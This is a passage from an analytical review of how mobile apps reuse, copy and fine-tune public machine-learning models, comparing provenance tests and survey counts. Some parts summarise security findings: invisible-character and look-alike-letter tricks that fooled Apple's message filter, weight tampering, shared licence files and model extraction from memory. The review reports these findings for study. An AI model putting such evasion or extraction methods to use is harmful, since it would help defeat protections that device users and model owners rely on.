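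Huang and Chen define L_total as the total length of both models, so "at least 80% similar" may not mean the same thing in the two papers. They may have meant the length of a single model, in which case the two thresholds would match for models of equal length.

There is little evidence for the 80% figure. The 2021 paper describes it only as "experimentally set up". Huang and Chen say that in a pilot study they compared fine-tuned models from Android apps with their known originals and found 80% to be a suitable baseline. They don't give the number of apps or explain how they established where the models came from.

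A pilot study of this kind can show that real derivatives usually score above 80% on the structural test. We don't know how often unrelated models also score that high, because measuring this false alarm rate would require a second group of models known to have a separate origin. Networks trained from scratch on a public design would be the hardest cases.

The 2021 app study relies on empirical thresholds and simply picks the most similar candidate. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes most provenance tests for language models for doing one or the other.

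### Changes that hide a real relationship

The tests can also miss derivatives. Parametric similarity is especially fragile because it counts only the longest unbroken run of identical layers. If an app copies the 156-layer network exactly except for one layer in the middle, 155 layers are identical, but the longest run is 78, so the score is 50%. Hu and colleagues counted every identical layer in the common subsequence, which would give 99.4%. The two scores aren't comparable unless all the changes are at one end of the network.

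Comparing layers by position can also fail when the app's model has an extra layer. TensorFlow's tutorial *Transfer learning and fine-tuning*, which trains a model to tell cats from dogs, rescales the pixel values before the backbone. If this step becomes a layer in the app's file, every later layer moves back one place and the test compares it with the wrong layer of the public model. Huang and Chen followed a TensorFlow tutorial for their own example and still got 98.7%, so their software may handle this case, but the procedure in their paper doesn't.

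The same tutorial uses images of 160 by 160 pixels, while the standard MobileNetV2 file takes 224 by 224. A smaller image gives a smaller grid at each layer, so the tutorial's backbone ends with a grid of 5 by 5 positions instead of 7 by 7. Because layers match only if they have the same shape, the structural score could drop close to the minimum even if the developer left every backbone weight unchanged. The test would work only if the public collection also had a 160-pixel version.

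Renaming the layers, as obfuscation does, also breaks every match.

Quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with less precision to make the model smaller and faster, affects both kinds of score. Developers can apply it when they convert a TensorFlow model to TensorFlow Lite, according to *THEMIS* (2025), a study of how to protect on-device models. Rounding changes the weights, so subtracting them from the originals no longer gives zero. Quantisation can also change the data type in the text that represents each layer.

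Sample layers from the two Android papers illustrate the second effect. Huang and Chen's is `MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6,[1,112,112,16],float32`. It has the same name and place in the network as the layer from the 2021 paper, but it has 16 values per position instead of 32 and stores them as decimals instead of whole numbers. Either difference alone would prevent a match.

One result in the 2021 study may reflect such a problem. The app Image Checker contained a model file named mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant.tflite, which sorted pictures into the ImageNet categories. The name and task suggest an unmodified, quantised MobileNetV1 from Google, which should score 100% against the right original, but Huang's team lists its similarity as 48.03%. The app's developer may have altered the model, or the team may have compared it with a different version of MobileNetV1.

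Even without quantisation, exact equality is a poor test of whether a layer came from a public model once a developer has fine-tuned it. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of how to merge fine-tuned networks, examined how fine-tuning changed one network's weights. With all the weights treated as the coordinates of a single point, the original network was 1,427.2 units from zero, and fine-tuning moved it 6.34 units, less than half a per cent of that distance. Yet only 6% or 7% of the weights in the three inner layers that the study lists stayed exactly the same.

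The parametric test would count all three of those layers as changed, even though they are nearly identical to the originals. Two networks trained from different random starting weights would probably be hundreds of times further apart. The model files therefore contain the information needed to separate the last two rows of the table, but the surveys checked only whether the differences were zero.

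These failures make a survey undercount derivatives, while networks trained from scratch on a public design make it overcount them. Nobody has measured either error on a set of app models with known histories, so we can't correct the published percentages.

### What newer tests could detect

Researchers have since developed tests that don't need identical layers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes how to test whether two models began from separate random weights, which the app surveys couldn't determine for fully retrained networks.

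Their test relies on the order of units within a layer being arbitrary. Swapping two units, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's answers. Separately trained models wouldn't be expected to have similar units in the same positions, but fine-tuning mostly leaves units where they were. The researchers shuffle one model's units many times and check whether the original order resembles the other model more closely than the shuffled orders do. If the two models are independent, the chance that the original order is a closer match than all of 99 shuffles is 1 in 100. A faster version pairs each unit with its closest counterpart in the other model and checks whether the paired units are in the same order in both models.

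Zhu's team tried the method on 21 language models with the same architecture, Meta's Llama 2. Twelve were fine-tuned from Llama 2 and nine were trained independently. The test identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs with a model whose further training lasted more than a third as long as the original training. A second test first matches similar units, so it also works if someone has reordered them, changed the architecture or retrained individual layers from scratch, but it doesn't give exact probabilities. Image networks also have interchangeable units, so the idea should work for MobileNetV2 too, but these experiments covered only language models.

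In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their method on several families of models, including MobileNetV2. They use the difference between the weights of the suspected parent and child to build a third network that represents what fine-tuning changed. All three networks then process a set of test images, and a trained comparison program scores how well the child and the third network together account for the parent's behaviour. Across all the families, real parents and children generally scored above 0.7 and unrelated models mostly below 0.2. In the MobileNetV2 families, unrelated models typically scored below 0.1, and even a model fine-tuned twice scored above 0.2 against its original.

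This method is designed for a model's owner who wants to prove that somebody reused it. The owner supplies test images based on the parent model's training data, and the parent's weights from before it was trained. A researcher who has only app files and a downloaded copy of MobileNetV2 would have to obtain both.

Other recent methods are less ready for use on apps. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that still works after a model has been fine-tuned or had parts removed, but it relies on attention layers, which MobileNetV2 doesn't have. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that scores based on weights fell for some fine-tuned language models, while its own measure stayed close to 1 for all of them. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) trains a detector to predict which individual weights fine-tuning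 has updated. This could help with changes scattered through a network.

A survey would also need to identify the right parent among several closely related models. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, did this for image models whose developers had retrained every layer. For each candidate parent, they estimate how its outputs would change if its weights shifted to those of the derived model, then choose the candidate whose estimate is closest to the derived model's real outputs. Shang and colleagues object that the method needs the fine-tuning data, which somebody reusing a model without permission is unlikely to disclose. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) adds that Yu and Wang tested it on small networks with fairly stark differences, whereas real models often start from a handful of bases and differ only in minor details. Apps built from the same few MobileNet files would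 pose this harder problem.

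## Identical models in many apps

Most of the repeated models in the app surveys are exact copies, which a checksum is enough to detect. Many developers add the same ready-made detector for faces, barcodes or text, so their apps contain identical files. Fine-tuned models are much rarer than exact copies.

### How common the copies are

In a survey published in 2021, Huang and colleagues found that 182 of 267 TensorFlow Lite models (68%) were unmodified models from Google Mobile Vision, a toolkit for detecting faces, barcodes and text. In the next crawl, published in 2022, Huang and Chen found that 1,120 of 1,345 models (83%) were from Mobile Vision. Of the 394 apps with models, 280 contained only Mobile Vision models. Huang and Chen classed only 56 models as fine-tuned.

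Without the Mobile Vision files, the number of models rose from 85 to 225 between the two crawls.

Copying was less common among the other models in the 2021 study. Huang's team found seven pairs of identical models in different apps. Four pairs classified images, two detected objects and one detected faces. The team also found near copies. For instance, a model listed as googlephotosgo2 had all the layers of a model from an app called GIF dd, plus one extra layer.

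Almeida and colleagues looked for copies in every framework they could read, and found that 318 of the 1,666 models in popular Google Play apps (19%) were unique in April 2021. They don't define "unique", which could mean distinct files, each appearing about five times on average, or files that appeared only once. Either way, at least 81% of the files had a duplicate in the sample.

The most popular model for object detection was FSSD, which Almeida's team also found in Google's own apps Gallery Go and Arts & Culture. BlazeFace, a small face detector from Google researchers, was also common. The team identified the purpose of 1,531 models, and 89% of those detected objects, faces or contours, or recognised text. Google's toolkits offer ready-made models for the same tasks, which probably explains a lot of the duplication, although the team didn't count models by supplier.

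### Google's ready-made detectors

Mobile Vision could find faces in photos and video and tell whether they were smiling, but it could not identify people, according to Android Authority's *Google Play Services update adds Mobile Vision, Text and Awareness APIs* (2016). It could also read text and scan several barcodes at once, at any angle. Google has since dropped Mobile Vision and asks developers to move to ML Kit, which has the same three features and others, including some for language.

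Developers can put ML Kit's face detector in the app or leave it to Google Play Services, as they can with the image labeller. They choose with one line in the file that lists the app's libraries, and *On-device machine learning solutions with ML Kit, now even easier to use* (Prins and Hu, 2020) gives both versions of that line. Leaving the face model out makes the app about 20 megabytes smaller. Developers already had the same choice for barcodes and text.

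According to Google, Play Services updates its models automatically and removes one only when the user has uninstalled every app that depends on it. A model inside an app works as soon as the user installs the app, even without a connection, but it stays the same until the developer rebuilds the app with a newer version of ML Kit. If Google fixes a fault in its face detector, apps that use the Play Services copy get the fix without their developers doing anything, while apps with their own copy may keep the old model for years.

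ML Kit also has models that an app downloads when it needs them. Handwriting recognition, for example, supports more than 300 languages, too many to include in every app. Each app stores its own copy of the models it downloads.

The duplicate rates above cover only model files inside apps, so they understate how many apps share Google's models. Prins and Hu wrote in June 2020 that more than 25,000 Android and iOS apps used ML Kit. That total doesn't separate apps by how their models were delivered, and it may include apps that used only the kit's cloud services.

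According to Google, ML Kit added versions that are built into the app. Some of the files that the two Huang studies attribute to Mobile Vision may therefore have come from ML Kit, but this would not change the number of copies.

An app can also get Google's models through another company's software, so counting suppliers can overstate the variety of models. The Austrian company Anyline sells a kit for scanning documents and codes. Its *Google ML Kit Dependency* tells Android developers to add Google's face detection or barcode module if they want certain features, and the code it gives puts Google's model inside the app. On iPhones, developers don't have to add anything because the same features use Apple's own software, which comes with the operating system.

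### Encrypted models from commercial suppliers

In the Chinese app stores, many of the shared models are commercial products. Sun and colleagues, who collected their apps between September 2018 and June 2020, also calculated checksums for encrypted models, since identical encrypted files have the same checksum even if nobody can read them. Only 22% of the encrypted models appeared in just one app each. The share was 75% on Google Play, 50% on Tencent My App and 19% on 360 Mobile Assistant. The Google Play figure comes from only 47 apps with encrypted models.

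The most widely shared model, SenseTime's SenseID_Motion_Liveness.model, was in 81 apps. It checks that the user is a live person, which a bank or lender might do before opening an account. Eight SenseTime models for reading text were in an average of 21 apps each. Of the encrypted SenseTime models, 82% were in more than one app, the highest share for any framework. Sun's team also names Megvii (the company behind Face++), Baidu, ULSee and Anyline among the main suppliers.

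These figures are probably too low. If a supplier encrypted the same model with a different key for each customer, the files would have different checksums and the method would count them as separate models. The matches also show that SenseTime often gave many customers the same encrypted file. An attacker who recovers the model from one app's memory then has the model used in every other app with that file. The 11 SenseTime models that Sun's team extracted were in 186 apps.

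Buying a model is usually much cheaper than making one. Sun and colleagues estimate that a team of five engineers would need a year and about $770,000 to develop a face model. Face++ charged between $50,000 and $200,000 a year for a licence that covered any number of phones and required no internet check. Smaller customers could pay $10,000 for up to 10,000 phones.

Some of the identical copies may be stolen. The kits check a licence file before they decrypt the model, but developers ship that file unprotected in the app, where anyone can copy it. The researchers found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, including one licence that 12 companies used. They consider illegal use likely, though they didn't ask the suppliers about individual licences.

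### Models that come with Apple's systems

Phones also come with built-in models that filter text messages, predict when the battery will finish charging and analyse the user's photos. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 Core ML files and folders from six sets of Apple's system software, including iOS 26.0, iPadOS 26.0.1, tvOS 26.6 and macOS 26.5, and from an iPhone X and a virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1.

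The total counts a model again for each system it appears on, so it is higher than the number of different models. The team listed 320 model files on the virtual iPhone alone. The largest groups were for speech (32 files), ranking search results (27) and managing power (22).

All 22 .mlmodel files from iPadOS were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS. The Apple TV software had 100 models in Apple's compiled format, a folder of files ready for the device to run. The team found exact copies of 51 of these in the other systems, and another 33 had matching descriptive data. Only ten were for the TV alone.

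Some files also stay the same for years. Four of the six message-filter files from the iPhone X, which ran iOS 16.7, were identical to files on the virtual iPhone with iOS 26.1.

Agyemang's team then tested whether small changes to a text message would make Apple's message filter misclassify it. The filter sorts messages into promotional and transactional ones. The team used 20 messages that the Indian English version of the filter had classified correctly. When they inserted invisible zero-width characters between the letters, the filter got 13 of the 20 wrong. Replacing Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same changed the classification of half of the messages.

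The copies of this filter from iOS, iPadOS and the virtual iPhone were identical files. As expected, the zero-width attack, which always makes the same changes, gave bit-for-bit identical outputs on all three. Attacks with random changes gave slightly different results in 11 to 16 of 1,422 tests for each pair of copies, because each run altered the messages differently.

The researchers ran the filters with Apple's desktop tools, so they didn't test whether an iPhone and an iPad would also match bit for bit. Twenty messages are too few to estimate how often the attack would work on real messages. The researchers also recorded only the filter's label, not where the phone would put the message.

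The iPhone filter is copied across devices, but it varies by language and region. The Indian English and Brazilian Portuguese versions are nine-layer networks that take text directly, while the US English version is a 21-layer network that takes messages converted into numbers. Zero-width characters changed 14 of 20 answers from the US version. The researchers didn't have Apple's software for converting the messages, so they used a substitute and describe the result as an approximate upper limit.

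They also altered 16 bytes in the weights of a model that helps decide how to present suggestions, which reversed its answer for seven of eight test inputs. Nothing on the phone checked whether the file had been changed. However, this required a jailbroken phone, on which the owner or an attacker has removed Apple's restrictions. The message attack is much easier, because the attacker only has to send a text.

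Hu and colleagues had found it very hard to extract trained weights from Core ML models in iOS apps. Agyemang's team made more progress with the system models, converting 155 compiled models into a form that standard tools can run and finding readable weights in 368 of the 1,137 items. A similar method might make the models in iOS apps easier to compare with public ones.

An app can depend on models that come with the phone, which users don't choose and app developers don't add. Anyline's kit does this for face detection on iPhones. Inspecting such an app would reveal a call to Apple's software but no model file.

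### One language model for many apps

Google and Apple now let apps use a language model that comes with the phone. Google's model, Gemini Nano, runs in AICore, a part of Android that also keeps the model up to date (Google, *Gemini Nano*). An app sends its text to AICore and gets the answer back. Developers can use ready-made functions for common tasks or write their own instructions to the model, according to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*.

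All the apps on a phone that use this service share one model, but different phones may have different versions. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) lists the phones on which apps could send Gemini Nano their own instructions in May 2026. The Pixel 9 had nano-v2, while the Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 had nano-v3. Most of the phones on the list were expensive recent models.

Apple's equivalent for developers is the Foundation Models framework. According to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), an app can use the framework to require answers in a fixed format, let the model call the app's functions, and customize the model with an adapter.

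An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes what a model does without changing the original weights. Apple's adapters use a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose that one layer of the model multiplies its input by a table of weights W. The adapter adds a correction made from two much smaller tables, A and B, so that the layer uses

W + B × A

If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains 4 million weights. B could have 2,000 rows and 16 columns, and A could have 16 rows and 2,000 columns. A and B together have 64,000 weights, 1.6% as many as W. Training changes only A and B, so many apps can share W and each add its own correction.

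Like feature extraction, an adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it changes the calculation inside the existing layers. Google seems to use adapters for its own functions too. A thenote.app summary of a Google post mentions separate LoRA adapters for individual features of Gemini Nano.

Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* offers developers a toolkit for teaching the model skills their app needs. According to *Training Custom Adapters*, a guide for developers, an adapter takes up about 160 megabytes and works with only one version of Apple's model. It won't load with any other version. Because the correction B × A is trained for one particular set of weights W, the developer has to train a new adapter whenever Apple changes the model.

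Apple has now dropped this approach. According to its page, the toolkit's last release doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. A developer who used adapters asked for an update in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a June 2026 thread on Apple's developer forum, and was told that Apple doesn't support adapters from version 27 on.

Apps that use Apple's model on the new systems therefore run the same weights, without corrections of their own. They can still behave differently, because developers write their own instructions and decide how to use the answers. Developers can also choose another model. Crosley, in *Apple Is Open-Sourcing the Foundation Models Framework*, reports from Apple's 2026 developer conference that a feature for shortening long conversations also works with other models that fit the framework's interface.

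### Apps with their own language model

Developers who want more control can supply an open model, whose weights anyone can download. In a 2026 talk that AI Engineer published, Google staff presented this as the alternative to Gemini Nano on Android. Software called LiteRT-LM runs the model.

Oliveira did this for Palabrita, an Android word-guessing game in which a language model writes the hints. Gemini Nano was unsuitable because it works on few phones and gives developers little control over how it generates text. The game instead offers Google's Gemma 4 E2B on phones with at least 8 gigabytes of memory and Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B on phones with at least 2. During development, Oliveira replaced an earlier Gemma model with Qwen3 in under eight hours. An app that depends on Gemini Nano would have to move to different software to make such a change.

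Two people with the same game may run unrelated models, and unrelated apps may contain the same one. LiteRT-LM needs models in its own file format, and developers can download popular models from Hugging Face that are already converted. Each app has its own copy, and the app's developer decides when to replace it.

These files are much larger than the image models in the surveys. Gemma 4 E2B is 2.6 gigabytes and Qwen3 0.6B is 614 megabytes. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* describes AI packs, which let developers send models through Google Play separately from the app's code. Google Play can deliver a pack with the app, soon afterwards or on demand. Each pack can be up to 1.5 gigabytes after compression, so Gemma 4 E2B would probably not fit in one. Google tells developers not to share a pack's model with other apps, so two apps with the same model would each store a copy.

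Almeida's team found no models outside the main app package in April 2021, but researchers doing a survey today would also have to look for AI packs. They would have to imitate several kinds of phone too, because developers can send different models to phones with different chips or amounts of memory.

The table shows which of these models a survey would find by opening the main app package.

| Model | Where the phone keeps it | Who updates it | In the main app package? |
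|---|---|---|---|
| ML Kit detector included in the app | In the app | App developer | Yes |
| ML Kit detector from Google Play Services | Google Play Services | Google | No |
| ML Kit handwriting or translation model | The app's own storage, after a download | App developer | No |
| Open model in an AI pack | A separate package or the app's own storage | App developer | No, but Google Play delivers it |
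| Gemini Nano | Android's AICore service | Google | No |
| Apple's language model | The operating system | Apple | No |

Counts of model files therefore leave out the shared language models, and there is little data on how many apps use them. Hau, Hassan and Zhou (2025), in *LLMs in Mobile Apps*, examined 149 open-source Android apps that use language models. Of these, 132 sent requests over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Google, and the study lists only four apps with a local model.

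Most of the 149 were small projects, at least half of them with a single contributor, so they may not resemble the popular apps in the earlier surveys. The study also came out before Apple opened its model to developers. A new survey could search apps for calls to AICore or Apple's framework, as Almeida and colleagues did for calls to cloud services. This would show how many apps can use the shared models, but not how often they do.

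## Fine-tuned models and the few bases behind them

Fine-tuned models are harder to count than exact copies because their files don't match any public file. Two surveys of Android apps excluded copies of Google Mobile Vision models and compared the other models with public ones. One traced about half of the remaining models to a public base, and the other found such models in about half of the remaining apps. These figures depend heavily on that exclusion. Models derived from a public base made up 16% of all models found in the survey published in 2021 and 4% in the one published in 2022.

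### How many models match a public one

Huang and colleagues found 267 TensorFlow Lite models in apps collected by 2021, of which 85 were not Mobile Vision files. Of those 85, 43 (50.6%) were more than 80% similar in structure to the closest model on TensorFlow Hub, and the team calls these fine-tuned.

Only 6 of the 43 models had a parametric similarity above 95%. Feature extraction produces scores this high, such as the 98.7% in the MobileNetV2 example in the section on similarity tests. The six are 7% of the 85 models and 2% of all 267.

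The paper lists individual scores for ten of the 43 models, all based on MobileNet. These scores probably measure parametric similarity, because seven are below 80% and every model in this group had to score above 80% on structural similarity. A skin cancer classifier in the app Palm Doctor scored 98.5%, a Pokémon identifier in My Pokemon 96.7%, a scene recogniser in Bei Ke 81.3% and a plant identifier in QQ Browser 75.0%. The other six scored between 30% and 48%, including models that recognise products in Taobao, actors in iQIYI and flowers in Baidu Image.

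Developers may have retrained many layers of the low-scoring models, but the comparison may also have missed some matches. It may have understated reuse in Image Checker's model (48.0%) and in four others that scored between 45% and 47%.

The paper also gives two figures for its main result. For the comparison with TensorFlow Hub, the results section gives 43 of 85 models, or 50.59%, but the introduction and conclusion give 61.18%, which would be 52 models. Elsewhere in the results, 52 is the number of models outside Mobile Vision that resembled another app's model, so the higher figure probably comes from that comparison. The paper's list of base models adds up to 43, which supports the lower figure.

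Hu and colleagues later repeated the higher percentage, citing the study for the claim that over 60% of models in industrial apps are structurally comparable to TensorFlow Hub models. They don't mention that it excludes the 182 Mobile Vision files.

Huang and Chen reported that, among apps collected by 2022, 53 of the 114 with models from outside Mobile Vision (46.5%) contained a fine-tuned model. Those 53 apps had 56 fine-tuned models in total. The 46.5% can't be compared directly with the 50.6%, because it is a share of apps rather than models. The table below recalculates both results with the same denominators.

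| Share with a public base | Huang and colleagues, apps collected by 2021 | Huang and Chen, apps collected by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Models, without Mobile Vision files | 43 of 85 (50.6%) | 56 of 225 (24.9%) |
| All TensorFlow Lite models | 43 of 267 (16.1%) | 56 of 1,345 (4.2%) |
| Apps, without those that had only Mobile Vision | Not reported | 53 of 114 (46.5%) |
| All apps with TensorFlow Lite models | Not reported | 53 of 394 (13.5%) |
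| All apps collected | Not reported | 53 of 63,112 (0.08%) |

Derivatives fell from 51% to 25% of the models outside Mobile Vision between the two studies. The later collection had 140 more of these models but only 13 more derivatives. The change in similarity formula doesn't explain the drop, because the 2022 formula is more lenient. Many of the additional models may have been ready-made models from other kits, since Huang and Chen would not have removed those. They don't describe the 169 models that had no public match.

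Only about one in 1,200 of the apps that Huang and Chen collected contained a model they could trace to a public base (last row), even though they chose categories where image models were likely.

### The bases

Both teams sorted the derivatives by the public model they most resembled.

| Base model | What it does | Derivatives, apps collected by 2021 | Derivatives, apps collected by 2022 | Apps with these derivatives, 2022 |
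|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 and V2 | Classifies images | 21 | 24 | 23 |
| COCO SSD MobileNet V1 | Draws boxes around objects and names them | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| DeepLabv3 | Marks which pixels belong to which object | 7 | 17 | 15 |
| InceptionV3 | Classifies images | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google Mobile Object Localizer | Finds objects in an image | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| SqueezeNet | Classifies images | 1 | 1 | 1 |
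| PoseNet | Locates parts of a person's body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 43 | 56 | 53 |

Five of the seven rows have the same number of derivatives in both studies, so the later count probably includes most of the models from the earlier one. We therefore shouldn't treat the two counts as independent. Of the 13 additional derivatives in the later count, ten are based on DeepLabv3 and three on MobileNet.

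The first row combines MobileNetV1 and MobileNetV2, which have different layers and which Google trained separately. Each comes in several widths and image sizes, with separate weights for each version. Apps use both generations, judging by file names such as mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant.tflite in Image Checker and pokemon_mobilenetv2.tflite in My Pokemon. Two derivatives in this row may therefore have no weights in common, and neither team reports how many started from the same file. The largest group derived from a single set of public weights could be much smaller than 21 or 24.

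But MobileNet's design also appears in other rows. The COCO SSD model has a MobileNetV1 backbone plus extra layers that draw the boxes, and it was trained on COCO, a collection of photos of everyday objects. One version of DeepLabv3 has a MobileNetV2 backbone. Hu and colleagues found what looks like this version in the app Sticker Maker Studio, in a file called deeplabv3_mnv2_pascal_trainval.tflite.

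The two rows with MobileNet in their names account for 30 of the 43 derivatives in the first study and 33 of the 56 in the second. If every DeepLabv3 derivative also had a MobileNet backbone, the totals would be 37 and 50. Most of the derivatives would then belong to the same design family, but they would still not all have the same weights, because training for detection or segmentation changes those of the backbone.

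Other surveys also found MobileNet in many apps. Almeida and colleagues describe it as the most popular architecture in their April 2021 sample, with variants for detection, segmentation and pose estimation as well as classification.

Li and colleagues looked for unmodified copies of 90 public TensorFlow Lite models in apps released up to 2021. In their table of ten commonly used models, 17 app providers used SSD MobileNet V1, and no more than three used any other model. Some developers had renamed the file to detect.tflite. Most of the 17 appear to be small developers, with names like LazyDroid and RajAppStudio.

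### Links between the app models

Huang and colleagues also compared the app models with one another and drew the result as a graph. Each point is a model, and a line joins two models if their structural and parametric similarities are both above 80%. Thicker lines mean greater similarity. The team then applied the Louvain method, which divides a network into groups with many links inside each group and few between them.

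The graph has seven main clusters, which roughly correspond to tasks such as image classification, object detection, segmentation and text recognition. Some object detectors and text recognisers are also linked to image classifiers. The researchers attribute this to the more complex tasks using a classifier as their backbone. Models for style transfer, which redraws a photo in the style of a painting, have few links to other clusters. Of the highly similar models, 75% have MobileNet's structure.

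Outside Mobile Vision, 52 of the 85 models had a close structural match in another model from the sample. Going by the paper's totals, 31 of the 52 also had a parametric similarity of 100% with at least one other model. The seven pairs of identical models from different apps account for only 14 of the 31. The other 17 may be near copies, such as a model with an extra layer added, but the team doesn't break the number down.

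A line in this graph is good evidence that two models have a common origin, but many models with a common base have no line between them. Suppose two developers each make a flower app from the same Google file of MobileNetV2. If both train only a new final layer, their models are 98.7% similar in both respects and a line joins them. If both also retrain the last 54 layers of the backbone, as TensorFlow's tutorial does, only the first 100 of the 156 layers stay the same. Their parametric similarity is then 64%, which is too low for a line.

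### Text and speech models

None of the 43 derivatives processes text or speech, and the few text models in the graph mostly differed from one another. The sample may explain this. Huang's team chose app categories related to images, and 255 of the 267 models were convolutional networks, which developers mainly use for images. Only 12 were recurrent networks, which process sequences such as sentences or sound. We can infer little from so few models about how developers of text and speech apps work.

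Almeida and colleagues included every app category but found only 17 models for text and 15 for audio among the 1,531 whose purpose they could identify in April 2021. Hu and colleagues examined 420 models from 68 of the iOS apps they had collected by September 2022 and found 23 for language and 10 for audio.

Unrelated apps sometimes use the same text model. Hu's team found files like tflite_langid.tflite, which identifies a text's language, in Camera Translator, the product checker Think Dirty and the social app Wizz. The name suggests a ready-made model that the developers added without retraining.

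### Why the percentages differ so much

Almeida and colleagues reported much lower figures for popular Google Play apps in April 2021. After they removed duplicates, 9.02% of the remaining models shared at least 20% of their weights with another model, and 4.2% differed from another in at most three layers. If these are percentages of the 318 unique models, they correspond to about 29 and 13 models. The paper doesn't give the counts, and no whole number out of 318 rounds to 9.02%, so the base may be slightly different.

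The lowest figure comes from Li and colleagues, who found unmodified public models in 175 of 23,466 cases, or 0.7%. (They describe the 23,466 as models in some places and as apps in others.)

| Study | Apps collected | What it counts | Compared with | Requirement | Copies removed first | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | By 2021 | Models | 91 public models | Over 80% similar structure | Mobile Vision files | 50.6% |
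| Huang and Chen | By 2022 | Apps | TensorFlow Hub models | At least 80% similar structure, by a more lenient formula | Apps with only Mobile Vision | 46.5% |
| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | Models | Other app models | At least 20% of weights shared | All duplicates | 9.0% |
| Almeida and colleagues | April 2021 | Models | Other app models | At most three layers different | All duplicates | 4.2% |
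| Li and colleagues | Released up to 2021 | Models or apps | 90 public models | Identical file | None | 0.7% |

The 4.2% in this table and the 4.2% calculated earlier for Huang and Chen match only by coincidence. The first is the share of distinct models that closely resemble another app's model, and the second is the share of all model files that resemble a public one.

The flower app whose developer retrained the last 54 layers of MobileNetV2's backbone shows how much the requirement matters. Its model still has nearly all of the public model's layers in the same order, so both Huang studies would count it as fine-tuned.

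Almeida's team would probably not count it, even if a second app in the sample had followed the same tutorial. The two models would share only the 100 frozen layers, which contain about 17% of the backbone's weights because MobileNetV2's later layers are much bigger than its early ones. That is just short of the required 20%. Li's team would not count either app, because retraining changes the file's checksum.

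If the developer had trained only a new final layer, the Huang studies would count this model too. Almeida's team would count it only if another model in the sample had the same backbone, and Li's team would still miss it.

The structural test tends to overcount models because it can include networks trained from scratch on a public design, while comparing weights between apps tends to undercount them.

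Among distinct models in apps from around 2021, the true share of derivatives may well be between 9% and 51%. It could fall outside that range, because the two studies also sampled different apps. Almeida's team examined the most popular apps, whose developers more often have the resources to train their own networks. Huang's team searched image-related categories, where a small developer with a few thousand photos has good reason to start from MobileNet.

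Counting apps instead of models also changes the result. An app with nine original models and one fine-tuned model counts as an app with a fine-tuned model, even though only a tenth of its models are fine-tuned. This helps explain why Huang and Chen found fine-tuned models in 46.5% of apps, but only 25% of models were fine-tuned.

Counts of apps can also overstate how many developers independently made the same choice. Li and colleagues found 353 AI apps from a single provider, Delivery Direto by Kekanto, in categories such as food and drink. If those apps contained the same derived model, a survey could count one decision as 353 cases of reuse.

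Almeida's team concluded that developers commonly take a widely available model and retrain only its last layers. Their percentages show that some developers do this, but 4.2% of distinct models is hard to describe as common. The team also searched for apps that retrain a model on the user's phone and found none. People with the same version of an app therefore probably have the same model weights, except in any models the app downloads later.

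### What a list of 91 public models misses

The 42 models for which Huang's team found no match may be original, or their bases may not have been on TensorFlow Hub. Huang and Chen mention another public collection, Model Zoo, but they compared the app models only with TensorFlow Hub.

Both lists of bases seem to have gaps. Neither includes the object detector FSSD or the face detector BlazeFace, though both were common in the popular apps that Almeida's team studied. EfficientNet is missing too, although Li and colleagues found unmodified copies of two sizes of EfficientNet-Lite in apps from three providers. The apps in the Huang samples may not have contained fine-tuned versions of these models, or may have contained versions that the comparison couldn't match.

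Hu and colleagues prepared attacks on ten models that appeared in both the Android and iOS versions of an app. Eight of them had a TensorFlow Hub match above 80%. The exceptions were a gender classifier from the photo app Gradient and a nudity detector from the social app Hoop. We can't use eight out of ten as an estimate for iOS, because the researchers picked models with a clear purpose and a readable Android version.

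The two Huang studies also covered only TensorFlow Lite, so a model adapted from a public Caffe version of MobileNet would not appear in either list.

Encrypted models are a smaller problem for these counts. *THEMIS* reports 21 encrypted TensorFlow Lite models and 1,345 readable ones, from a collection that was probably much the same as Huang and Chen's. Even if all 21 were derivatives, the share outside Mobile Vision would rise only from 25% to 31%. These figures exclude encrypted models in other formats, such as those from SenseTime.

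### No newer count

More recent papers have collected models from apps, but none seems to report an updated share of fine-tuned models. *THEMIS* appeared in 2025, but its total of 1,345 readable models is the same as Huang and Chen's, and its crawl covered 63,121 apps, only nine more than theirs. It therefore provides little information about newer apps.

*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) examined 173,905 apps published on Google Play in 2021 and 2022. Of these, 674 contained TensorFlow packages. The researchers extracted 244 TensorFlow Lite models to test whether existing tools could convert them into a format that allows training.

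Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) extracted 89 models from 38,387 apps on Google Play and the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant for *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*. They sorted the models by task, with 40 for image classification and 31 for object detection, but not by base model. Some do specialised tasks of the kind developers often fine-tune models for, such as recognising retinal diseases, banknotes or rotten fruit. Wei and colleagues cite the two Huang studies as evidence that developers reuse public models.

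In the 2026 survey *SoK*, Huang and colleagues describe "widespread reuse" of AI models in mobile apps. The attacks they cite as evidence again include those from the 2021 and 2022 papers.

The published shares of fine-tuned models describe Android apps from about 2020 to 2022 and may no longer hold, since developers replace models fairly often. Li and colleagues found that 2,225 of 4,818 updated AI apps (46%) had also changed their model. The supply of public models has also changed. TensorFlow Hub is now part of Kaggle, and small language models are available for phones. A new survey might find more fine-tuning, because the tools are now easier to use, or less, because apps can now call a model that comes with the phone.

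## Why a weakness in a base model can carry over to its derivatives

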